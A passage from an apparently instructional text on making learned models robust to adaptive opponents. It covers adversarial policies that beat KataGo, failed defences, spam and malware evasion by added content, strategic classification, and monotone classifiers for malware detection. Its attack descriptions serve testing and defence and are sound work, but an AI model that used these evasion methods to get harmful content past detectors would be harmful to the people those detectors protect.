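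A cheaper search affects some patterns more than others. More fraudsters would learn about the mark, but faking the sign would still cost 50. Automation could also reduce manipulation costs that are mainly labour, such as the cost of rewriting a message so that it passes a filter and still persuades the reader. An owner who adds prices to the audit table should therefore record why each pattern seems safe. If the only reason is that nobody is likely to find the pattern, the owner should check that entry again whenever better search tools appear.

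## Testing the model against an opponent that learns

A model's owner can estimate losses only for the patterns that an audit has found. To look for others, the owner can freeze the model, train an opponent to beat it, and measure how often the opponent succeeds. The most thorough published tests of this kind use the board game Go. In these tests, a program too weak to beat human amateurs learned to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

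### The procedure and what it measures

Before the test, the owner freezes the model and everything else the opponent would meet in use, including decision thresholds and any filters. The owner also decides what the opponent gains from each outcome, what it may change and what access it has, such as unlimited queries. The opponent then trains against the frozen system and keeps the tactics that work. After training, the owner counts the opponent's successes in new trials. If the model has a defence, the test should be adaptive, meaning that the opponent knows the defence and designs its attack to defeat it.

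Write U(σ, h) for the average gain of an opponent who uses strategy σ against the model h. The model's exploitability is then

E(h) = max over σ of U(σ, h)

Training finds some strategy σ̂, which may not be the best one, so

U(σ̂, h) ≤ E(h)

The test result is therefore a lower bound on exploitability. In the fraud example, suppose a tester fakes only the stable sign. This never helps, so the tester reports a gain of 1 per attempt, although the exploitability is 19.05. More trials would make the figure of 1 more precise but would not bring it closer to 19.05.

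A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one means little unless we know how much access and computing power the opponent had. The owner should therefore report both along with the opponent's success rate. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) set three standards for a Go program. It should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, training an opponent that beats it should take a lot of computation, and extra computing time during the game should help it overcome its weaknesses.

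### Self-play and the cyclic group

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo learned Go by self-play. It played both sides of a very large number of games, and its neural network trained on the results. The network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. During a game, KataGo also searches ahead from the current position. Programmers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves.

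In self-play, a program practises against the same network, so its opponent improves whenever the program does but has the same blind spots. Mathematicians have proved that self-play converges to a strategy nobody can exploit, but only for idealised versions of it.

One of KataGo's blind spots was the cyclic group, a group whose stones form a ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 article from the research institute FAR.AI, KataGo's developer suggested that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn how to judge them, and that what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. The network's way of judging whether a group is safe is thus a dataset-specific pattern. It works in nearly all the games the program plays against itself, but an opponent can deliberately create positions where it fails.

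### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversarial policy (a strategy developed to beat one particular player) against the Go program KataGo. Their program could make only legal moves. It had no access to the parameters of KataGo's network, but it could get the network's output for any position, as can anyone who runs a copy of KataGo.

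The program started with a random network, so it would have lost almost every game to the latest KataGo and learned little. The team therefore trained it first against early versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and then against KataGo with more and more search. When the program looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first weakness the opponent found was trivial. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo was using, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even stones that are certain to be captured. The opponent left such stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed too early, and the opponent then passed and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training the opponent took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

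Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they trained a new opponent against the defended version, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training, it discovered the ring. The table shows how the new opponent did against KataGo without the added rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's wins |
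|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The team estimated that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the adversary's 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at that level of search is at least 0.946 out of 1. More search helped KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The adversary's win rate at 10 million visits is also imprecise, because 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 83%.

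The opponent program beat KataGo without being good at Go. It lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo easily beats. In a typical game, the program placed a group of stones, KataGo surrounded them with a ring, and the program then surrounded the ring. KataGo had many chances to save its stones, but its network usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

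Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, which completed or broke the ring. A few features in one layer responded very differently to the two positions in a pair. Later training on cyclic positions changed the same features, which is further evidence that the ring itself caused the error.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the program's games. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server, playing without computer help. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

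The opponent program did much worse against two other strong Go programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players were better at applying the strategy to other programs, and some have used it to beat both of these and FineArt, whose code is not public. An owner who tests a system only with an automated attack trained against a different one could therefore miss a weakness that a person would know how to exploit.

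Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Still, their result shows that neither being very good at a task nor training through contests guarantees that a model will be hard to exploit.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with the cyclic attack already under way. The original opponent's win rate fell steadily, and the opponent won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, with about half as much computing as before. It won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though the network now used 4,096 visits. The earlier result correctly measured the network's resistance to the old attack but greatly underestimated how exploitable the network was.

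Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks that had trained longer on such positions, and they built two more defences. The table shows how newly trained opponents did against each.

| Defended program | New opponent's tactic | Visits per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
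| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The opponent that won 65% of its games against the December network won 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo's developer added positions from that opponent's games to the training data in February 2024, but another opponent still won 56% of its games against the May network. Different opponents played the two networks, so the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't show that KataGo had become weaker.

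In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo plays a move that lets the opponent capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a dead group of the opponent's comes back to life. The developer checked the network's output for these positions and found that its predictions were the same whichever version of the rule applied. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from ordinary games. Similar shapes turn up fairly often in those games, but there the rule makes no difference and the move is harmless.

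For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that opponent. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every earlier opponent, but the last one still won 42% of games, though its training used only 26% as much computing as KataGo's. The team also trained a separate opponent that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of KataGo's training computing. It won 81% of games against KataGo with 512 visits but only 4% with 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder without ruling them out.

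For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why KataGo misjudged large rings, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The team estimated that the new program reached the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, but an opponent trained against it won 78% of games even when the program had twice that many. The original opponent, without further training, still won 2.5% of games against the program at 512 visits.

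"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" concludes that convolutional networks were not the cause of the weakness and that self-play was a likely one. This is an argument by elimination, since the study didn't train an equally strong program by another method. The paper also reports that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and suggests that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In its nine rounds of attack and defense, however, producing the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

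These results cover networks released up to May 2024 and appear to be the latest published measurements of their kind. KataGo has since adopted transformers, according to *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. The notice reports stronger play with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but this doesn't show that the new networks are harder to exploit.

### A card game in which equal players were not equally safe

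In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) tested whether two models that do equally well against each other are also equally hard to exploit. The models played Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. Players hide their hands and decks, so a program can't search ahead without guessing which cards its opponent holds.

ByteRL, the winner of the 2022 competition, chooses each move with a single pass through its network, without searching. Rubin's program generates several plans for its turn, samples possible hidden cards, and picks the plan that does best on average. It won 50.5% of one set of games against ByteRL, so the two programs were about equally strong.

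Rubin then froze each program and trained an opponent against it, using an attack that other researchers had used on ByteRL. ByteRL and the version of Rubin's program that sampled 16 sets of hidden cards had been almost level in direct play. By the end of training, ByteRL's opponent was winning 90.1% of games, while the opponent of Rubin's program was winning only 61.9%.

The two tests aren't fully comparable because their settings differed. In the direct games, Rubin's program sampled 64 sets of cards and didn't know what was in the other player's deck, whereas in the exploitation test it sampled 16 and did know. When it sampled 64 in the exploitation test, the opponent won 69.3% of the time, so extra sampling didn't make the program harder to exploit. Rubin says nobody has measured how exploitable the program is with the larger search it used in its official games.

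The evidence comes from one preprint, one game and one method of attack, and a different attack might work better against a program that searches. But the gap is large enough that an owner choosing between two models should not judge which is harder to exploit by playing them against each other.

### The Marines and the detection system

People can also play the opponent. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, describes one such test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system that used a camera and a learned model to detect approaching people. For six days, a group of US Marines walked around while engineers improved the model. On the seventh day, the engineers put the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the Marines to touch it without being detected.

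Eight Marines tried to approach without the model detecting them, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres. Two others crept up under a cardboard box, audibly giggling, and another walked up covered in branches from a fir tree. A human guard would probably have noticed any of them. The model had learned from data on people walking, which did not include people who looked like this.

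This was an adaptive test with almost no budget. The Marines couldn't access the model's parameters, but they had spent a week supplying its training data and knew what a person looked like in it. They could also do things that a programmer might not have thought of. The rules of Go define every move an opponent can make, but a software opponent testing this detector would have to choose from a programmer's list of disguises, which might not have included the cardboard box.

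The story is weak evidence about the detector. Scharre heard it from a DARPA official, and it doesn't come with a published detection rate. A detector that caught 30% of such approaches would still miss all eight about 6% of the time, and more often if the two men under the box count as one attempt. The test also needed some Marines to walk up to the system without disguises that day, to show whether it missed the others because of their disguises or because it was working badly in a new place.

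Owners who use human testers should include such a comparison and record how long the testers had, what they knew and what reward they were offered. They should also check that a successful trick would serve a real opponent's purpose. A cardboard box is good enough for a tester who only has to touch a robot, but it may be useless to a soldier who has to carry equipment and fight on arrival.

### Tests that make a model look safer than it is

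Most misleading results come from the choice of attacker. The attacker may be too weak, repeat old attacks, run out of computing time or pursue a goal that no real opponent has.

Wang and colleagues tried a few simple hand-written strategies for comparison, and none worked well against the version of KataGo that had the passing rule. A tester who had tried only these would have concluded that the program was robust. The learned opponent, which used the cyclic attack, beat the same version in all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search.

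A fixed set of attacks goes out of date as soon as the model is trained on it. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from quantum computing, where a neural network reads a series of measurements and works out which errors have occurred. An attacking program made the network fail in 91.2% of attempts. After the network had trained on such attacks, the same program succeeded in 16.2% of attempts, and successful attacks on the weak point it had exploited most fell by 96%. But a new attacker trained against the improved network found a different weak point, which then accounted for most of the successful attacks.

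*ResTNet* (2024) has the same problem. It describes a Go network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The network substantially reduced the success rate of an existing cyclic attack, which had been 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe this as a test on cyclic positions from the earlier work, so it does not measure how the network would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

It can be hard to tell when an opponent's training budget is too small, because the opponent may stop improving long before it has found the best attack. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, the opponents in rounds five, six and eight did fairly badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against, which made those versions seem more robust than the rest. But the opponent from round nine, which had trained for longer, beat all of those versions even when they searched heavily, and Tseng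 and colleagues concluded that the earlier opponents had got stuck.

An owner should therefore plot the opponent's success against the computing it has used, and repeat the training from several starting points. If success is still rising when the budget runs out, the final figure is too low. A flat curve is better evidence, but it isn't proof, because an opponent can get stuck, as some did. The budget should also be at least as much as real opponents might spend in total.

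### Opponents that sabotage themselves

Giving the attacker an unrealistic goal can make a model look much worse than it is. Testers usually tell the attacker to make the model's score as low as possible. This is realistic in Go, because whatever one player loses the other gains. But in a cooperative task, the attacker shares the model's reward and can reduce it by refusing to do its own part. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.

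In one small game, a player has an action that takes a point from both players whatever the other does. An attacker told to hurt its partner will always choose that action. The partner can't improve its result by changing its own behaviour, so the test reveals no flaw that the partner could fix.

Their solution is to allow only attackers whose behaviour would make sense with some partner. If σ is the attacker's strategy and BR(π′) is the set of best responses to a partner who plays π′, the attacker must satisfy

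σ ∈ BR(π′) for at least one possible partner π′

In the small game, this rules out the destructive action. The tested player can then guarantee an average of half a point by playing its two actions equally often, so there is something for it to learn.

Lauffer and colleagues find such attackers with a method they call rational policy gradient, which adds a training partner called a manipulator. The attacker learns only to maximize its reward when playing with the manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its play so that the habits the attacker learns will work badly with the model under test.

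One test used a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn a joint reward for the meals they serve. An agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself. It learned to pass the other cook clockwise, which works when both cooks do it. The attacker learned to pass anticlockwise, and the pair scored 4.6 because each kept waiting for the other to move aside. Passing anticlockwise is a sensible habit, so a new partner who meant no harm might do it too.

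Self-sabotage would have hidden this, because any cook would fail with a partner who blocks the kitchen. Agents trained by two older methods, which also reward low scores with unfamiliar partners, stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. That test is still appropriate if somebody would gain from blocking the kitchen, so the model's owner has to decide who the opponent is before choosing its goal.

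Ruling out sabotage doesn't guarantee a strong attacker. In another experiment, two agents earned a reward for collecting coins of the same colour. Every agent, however it had trained, scored zero against an attacker free to sabotage. An agent trained by self-play earned 0.98 in training and 0.96 against one attacker that had to behave sensibly. It earned only 0.16 against another such attacker, which looked for behaviour that a different agent could cope with but this one couldn't. Testing it against only the first of these two attackers would have revealed almost no weakness, so an owner should use several kinds of attacker and report the most damaging realistic result.

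## Choosing which patterns the model may use

An owner who knows which patterns a model relies on, and how hard each is for an opponent to fake, must decide which ones to keep. One policy is to use every pattern that predicts the outcome. Another is to use only the causes of the outcome, and a third is to use only patterns that are hard to fake. A fourth allows patterns that are easy to fake, but only as reasons for suspicion.

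### Use everything that predicts

The argument for using every pattern is that extra information does no harm as long as nobody reacts to the model. In the fraud example, a detector that ignores the mark costs 3,960 at the training site, four times as much as one that uses it. An owner who drops a useful pattern for fear of an opponent bears the extra cost even if the opponent never appears.

An adversary may need very little effort to defeat a model. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained spam filters on two public email collections, with accuracies of 96.5% and 99.7%. They then simulated a spammer who knew the filters' weights. Adding seven words that the first filter associated with legitimate mail got every spam message past it, and four words were enough for the second.

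An owner can keep all the features and still stop the model from depending on only a few. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained linear classifiers to withstand the deletion of any K features from each case, where deleting a feature means setting it to zero. The penalty for a case is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s)

Here x holds the features, w their weights, and y is +1 or −1. Without s, this is the usual penalty for a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier. That penalty is zero once the score is on the correct side by at least 1. The term s is the sum of the K largest contributions to the correct answer. Suppose four features contribute 3, 1, 1 and 1. Deleting the largest cuts the total from 6 to 3. If each contributes 1.5, the total is still 6, but deleting one leaves 4.5, so training favours the even spread.

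In a synthetic test with one especially informative feature, the SVM's error rose as Globerson and Roweis deleted that feature from more of the test cases, while their classifier's error stayed about level. Their classifier also lost less accuracy than the SVM on handwritten digits when they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels, but they chose the pixels at random, which is easier to withstand than an opponent who deletes the most damaging ones. On a public spam dataset, their classifier beat the SVM even with no deletions, possibly because the SVM had overfitted a training set of only 50 emails. On mail from one researcher's own inbox, the advantage disappeared after about 20 deletions, when both classifiers did no better than always choosing the more common class.

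The method also needs more computation. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, it solves for about a million variables, compared with 2,000 for an SVM.

Its main limitation is that faking a feature does more damage than deleting it. In the fraud example, the model relies on the stable sign when the mark is missing, but a fake mark outweighs that sign. Similarly, a spam filter trained to cope with missing words has no particular protection against added ones.

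### Use only causes of the outcome

Research on lending, hiring and admissions suggests a stricter policy. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) imagine a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. The company gets better applicants if contributing makes people better engineers. But if good engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra work doesn't improve anyone's engineering or help the company identify good engineers.

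They measure the difference by comparing the outcome Y before and after people respond to a classifier f:

I(f) = E[Y after the response to f] − E[Y]

The classifier encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. Changing a feature can change the outcome only if the feature is a direct or indirect cause of the outcome.

"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that designing classifiers to encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering cause and effect. Suppose we know that A and B are directly linked but not which one causes the other. We can treat B as the outcome, let people change only A, and ask for a classifier that leads them to improve B. Such a classifier exists exactly when A causes B. A method that could always find one, or show that none exists, would therefore reveal the direction of every link. Past records alone generally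 can't reveal it, so the model's owner needs experiments or outside knowledge. The proof assumes that there is always some change to a cause that improves its effect on average.

Using a non-causal feature doesn't always lead to gaming. A test score doesn't cause skill, but if studying is an easier way to raise it than cheating, applicants will study. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example where changing a cause and its effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. To predict how people will respond, the model's owner therefore needs to know how hard each change is, as well as which features are causes.

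*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) proposes a learning method that accounts for both how people change their features and how those changes affect outcomes. Góis and colleagues ask when a classifier that uses only causes of the outcome is also the most accurate. In their loan model, income helps cause repayment. Education predicts repayment only because both depend on the borrower's social and economic background, which the bank can't observe.

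Góis and colleagues' strongest result requires the background's influence to be limited. Suppose borrowers from a favourable background repay if they earn at least 30,000, and everyone else repays only if they earn at least 40,000. Between those incomes the outcome is ambiguous because it depends on the borrower's background, which the bank can't see. Góis and colleagues assume that anyone in this range can get out of it with a limited amount of effort.

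The bank can then demand an income of 40,000 and ignore education. If applicants have a budget of 15,000, meaning they are willing and able to raise their income by up to that amount, everyone who earns at least 25,000 will reach 40,000 and repay. The bank will reject everyone else, all of whom would have defaulted. It makes no mistakes, and the same holds for any larger budget. With a budget of 5,000, however, a borrower from a favourable background who earns 32,000 can't reach 40,000, so the bank rejects someone who would have repaid. Góis and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, some causal classifier makes no errors once the budget is large enough. If the bank also counted education in applicants' favour, some could game the rule and then default.

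This doesn't work if the background affects the chance of repayment at every income. For that case, Góis and colleagues divide the expected logarithmic penalty after people respond into three parts:

penalty = incomplete information error + transfer error + remaining uncertainty

The classifier's total penalty has three parts. Incomplete information error comes from what the features don't reveal about the borrower's background, transfer error comes from using a rule learned before people changed their behaviour, and the rest is randomness that no classifier can remove. A classifier that uses only income lacks the information education provides about background, so its incomplete information error may be larger. But if it was the best income-only classifier before people responded, it has no transfer error, because the relation between income and repayment stays the same. Its total penalty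 therefore has an upper limit, while the penalty of a classifier that also uses education has none, because applicants can make education arbitrarily misleading.

The researchers tested the theory on data they generated from their own causal model. As the applicants' budget grew, the most accurate linear classifier put less weight on the non-causal feature, and eventually none. When the budget was larger than the bank had expected, a classifier that used both features made more errors, but one that used only the causal feature did not. These simulations confirm that the mathematics works as described, but they can't show whether real borrowers behave this way. A further test used real data for the observed feature.

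### What stricter rules cost honest people

In the loan example, a borrower from a favourable background who earns 35,000 would have repaid anyway, but now has to earn another 5,000 to get the loan. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a classifier as the average cost of getting accepted for people who deserve it:

B(f) = E[ min over x′ with f(x′) = 1 of c(x, x′) | y = 1 ]

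Milli and colleagues assume that moving to features associated with a better outcome takes more effort the further a person moves, and that moving to worse ones takes none. Every classifier then in effect requires some minimum chance of a good outcome. The most accurate minimum is 50% if nobody games the classifier. Gaming may make a higher minimum more accurate, but Milli and colleagues prove that any gain in accuracy over the 50% rule also increases the burden on deserving people.

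The burden can also differ between groups. If one group pays twice as much as another to make the same changes, its burden is twice as large, and the gap grows as the institution raises the minimum. The gap can grow even when the costs are equal, if deserving members of one group tend to have features that make them look riskier.

Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the required score increased the gap in burden. How much it increased depends on how hard it is to gain a point, which Milli and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They recommend choosing a minimum between the one set by the 50% rule and the one that is most accurate for the institution. They also suggest leaving out features that burden people heavily and add little accuracy.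 For example, a university might drop a standardised test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars.

Góis and colleagues reply that this analysis assumes that changing one's features never changes the outcome. In their model, applicants still lose in the short term when the bank anticipates their response, because fewer of them get loans. They may gain in the long term if an unaffordable loan does them enough harm. The harm has to exceed

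(average extra effort + value of a loan × share who lose approval) / share who avoid an unaffordable loan

Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant and the stricter rule requires extra effort equivalent to 0.05 on average. Suppose also that 10% of applicants lose approval, half of whom would have defaulted, and another 20% raise their income instead of gaming the rule and defaulting. The applicants then gain overall if a default harms the borrower by more than (0.05 + 0.10)/0.25, or 0.6. A bank would have to measure these quantities among its borrowers.

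### Detectors mostly see effects

The argument for causal features doesn't apply well to detecting fraud or malware. A borrower who raises their income may become a better risk, but a malware author doesn't want to write harmless software. Also, most of what a detector can observe is an effect of the label. For example, a program encrypts a user's files because its author wrote it to demand a ransom. A detector limited to the causes of maliciousness would need information about the author's intentions and would have to ignore the encryption.

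A more useful rule is to rely on patterns the opponent cannot change without giving up its aim. Ransomware has to read and write the files it encrypts. In the fraud example, delivery to an address with no link to the cardholder is also an effect of the fraud. It is useful to the bank because the fraudster wants to receive the goods, and it would be hard to find a linked address where they could collect them.

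Milli and colleagues' assumption that the label stays fixed fits much better here than in lending. A harmless program doesn't become more harmless when its developer changes it to satisfy an antivirus product, so the developer's effort does nothing except avoid a false alarm. The owner of a detector therefore can't justify false alarms by saying that they encourage people to improve.

### Use only what is costly to fake

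Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, applied a version of this rule to a real detector. They started with an earlier system's 13 feature categories and asked which changes an attacker could easily make without breaking the malware. They kept all or part of eight categories, leaving about 100,000 of 200,000 features. The table lists some of their decisions.

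| Feature | What an attacker can easily do | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses the program contacts | Replace them, for example by using a proxy | Dropped |
| Descriptive data in the file's header | Change it freely | Dropped |
| Library functions the program imports | Add more, but not easily remove those it needs | Kept |
| Files the program opens, reads or writes | Add more, but not easily remove those it needs | Kept |
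| Use of a packer, a tool that hides a program's contents | Start using one, but not stop without becoming easier to detect | Kept |
| Digital signature from a trusted company | Remove it, but not obtain one | Kept |

Most of the retained features are easier to change in one direction than the other. An attacker can easily make a program open an extra file and ignore the contents, but can't easily stop it from opening a file it needs. Dropping every feature that is easy to change in at least one direction would therefore lose a lot of useful evidence.

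The decisions also depend on the researchers' judgement of what is easy for an attacker to do. Microsoft, in a post about its Defender antivirus, describes attackers who impersonated legitimate businesses to obtain trusted signing certificates for their malware. Incer and colleagues tried to guard against weak signatures by accepting only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data. That makes a useful signature harder to get, but the model's owner should still treat any judgement of how hard this is as an estimate and check it against what attackers manage to do.

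### Use cheap patterns for suspicion but not for trust

Incer and colleagues took advantage of the one-way costs by training a monotone classifier. They coded every feature so that an attacker could easily raise its value but not lower it. For example, a program with a trusted company's signature gets a 0 for that feature, and one without it gets a 1. The classifier f, which gives 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "harmless", must then satisfy

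if x_j ≤ x′_j for every feature j, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Raising any feature can therefore never make a program look less suspicious. If the classifier flags a program, even an attacker who knows the model completely can't evade detection with any combination of the easy changes on the researchers' list.

To measure how much the restrictions reduced detection, they trained classifiers on program scans from before each of five dates in 2013 and 2014 and tested them on scans from immediately afterwards. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the ordinary classifier detected an average of 74.6%, compared with 61.9% for the monotone one. The difference of about 13 percentage points combines the effects of dropping features and of the one-way rule, so it doesn't show how much each reduced detection.

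Fleshman and colleagues used a simpler version of the rule. In a linear classifier, they prevented any weight w from falling below zero, so that it flags a case when

w·x ≥ |b|

where the features x are never negative and b is a fixed number learned in training. Evidence of harmlessness helps to set this threshold during training, but in use it can't cancel evidence of malice. For neural networks, they restricted the weights in the same way. They tested both kinds of model against an attacker who had full knowledge of the model but could only add content.

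| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, no negative weights | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, no negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| N-Gram, a linear model of six-byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 emails | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

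For malware, most of the loss came from missed cases. MalConv's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, but the share of its warnings that were correct barely changed. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable because antivirus companies generally prefer a missed threat to a false alarm. The 2006 spam filter lost more on both measures. It missed 18% of spam, up from 0.7%, and 8.8% of the messages it flagged were legitimate, up from 2.6%.

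The 0.6% of files that got past MalConv did so because of a pattern specific to the training data. The network fills the unused space after a short file with a special padding value, and malicious files in the training data were shorter on average than harmless ones, so the model learned to treat padding as slightly suspicious. Content added by the attacker replaced some of the padding and made the file look less suspicious. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. The model was monotone in its features, but adding content to a file could still lower one of them. The researchers proposed removing the padding's influence during training.

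*Mal2GCN* (2021) cites other studies in which attackers got malware past the restricted MalConv by appending content, so its protection was weaker than the original test suggested. *Mal2GCN* applies the same restriction to a model based on how a program's functions call one another, and reports that both parts of the model needed it to resist added code. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* describes models that read a log of a program's behaviour, where each new line can only raise the probability that the program is malicious. Restricting the weights doesn't guarantee that everything an attacker can easily do will raise the features or leave them unchanged, so the owner of such a model should also check this.

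The method is also limited to problems where the opponent benefits from only one kind of error. A malware author wants a malicious program to pass as harmless, while the developer of a harmless program normally doesn't want it flagged. But if someone could profit from getting a competitor's product blocked, a monotone classifier would make that easier, because any suspicious content they managed to add to the product would count against it. For images with many possible labels, Fleshman and colleagues found only limited benefits, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks defeat their method.

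Researchers have looked for compromises that lose less accuracy. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, tried softer limits on the weights. Incer and colleagues kept the strict classifier, added an ordinary one, and flagged a program if either classifier did. To keep the combined false alarm rate at about 1%, they had to make each classifier more cautious about flagging programs than it would have been alone.

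The combination detected 73% of malware, almost as much as the ordinary classifier. The monotone part alone detected 56%, and easy changes would not help those programs escape. An attacker could use such changes to hide the other 17%. The researchers' list of easy changes implies this, but they did not test it by attacking the combined system.

Microsoft also runs monotone models alongside its ordinary ones. It introduced them in late 2018 after reading the paper by Incer and colleagues, but its models ignore trusted signatures, unlike those in the paper. The company says that its monotone models detect less malware overall, but that one of them protects about 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches. It also says they are key to stopping attacks like the one on Cylance, in which attackers add text from a game. These are the company's own claims, but they show that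 the method is practical at a large scale.

### Three rules for the fraud detector

The bank in the fraud example can choose among three rules. It can weigh both clues, as the original detector does; it can use only the stable sign; or it can flag a payment whenever either clue is suspicious. Under the last rule, a fraudulent-looking mark is enough to flag a payment, but an honest-looking mark can't clear a payment whose stable sign is suspicious.

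The either-clue rule catches 99% of careless fraudsters, who leave the mark as it is, because both clues look honest for only 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, of them. If fraudsters fake the mark, the rule still catches the 80% with a suspicious sign. An honest payment passes only when both clues look honest, so the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%.

The table uses the same 10,000 payments and the same costs as before, with a missed fraud costing as much as 99 false alarms.

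| | Weigh both clues | Stable sign only | Flag if either is suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless frauds caught | 95% | 80% | 99% |
| Frauds with a fake mark caught | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| Cost if all fraudsters are careless | 990 | 3,960 | 2,475 |
| Cost if all fraudsters fake the mark | 10,395 | 3,960 | 4,356 |
| Cost at a new site where the mark is noise | 9,900 | 3,960 | 6,930 |

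The best rule depends on how many fraudsters fake the mark. If fewer than about 20% do, weighing both clues is cheapest. Between about 20% and 79%, the either-clue rule is cheapest, and above about 79% the bank should use only the stable sign. Once every fraudster fakes the mark, keeping it as a reason for suspicion catches no additional fraudsters and adds 396 false alarms.

The bank can't estimate this share from old payments alone, because the share depends on which rule it chooses. Under the either-clue rule, faking the mark helps only in the 19% of frauds where the mark looks fraudulent and the sign looks honest. At the earlier prices, a fraudster who knows the rule gains an average of 3.81 per attempt, compared with 19.05 against the original detector and 4 against the stable sign alone. Fewer fraudsters might therefore bother to learn how to fake the mark.

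The either-clue rule is still vulnerable to ordinary distribution shift. At a new site where the mark is noise, it flags 60% of honest payments, because half of the honest customers have a mark that looks fraudulent. Treating an easily faked pattern only as a reason for suspicion stops an opponent from using it to gain trust, but the pattern is no more accurate at other sites. A bank that plans to use one detector at many sites should therefore drop the mark, even if every fraudster is careless.

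## Retraining, randomising and monitoring while opponents adapt

Choosing patterns carefully makes faking them less profitable, but opponents will keep looking for other weaknesses once the model is in use. The owner can train the model on simulated attacks before release, and later retrain it on real attacks, vary the checks at random, keep details secret and monitor the results.

### Training on simulated attacks

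Adversarial training, which uses inputs that a simulated attacker has altered, looks for the parameters θ that make the average penalty small after the worst permitted alteration δ:

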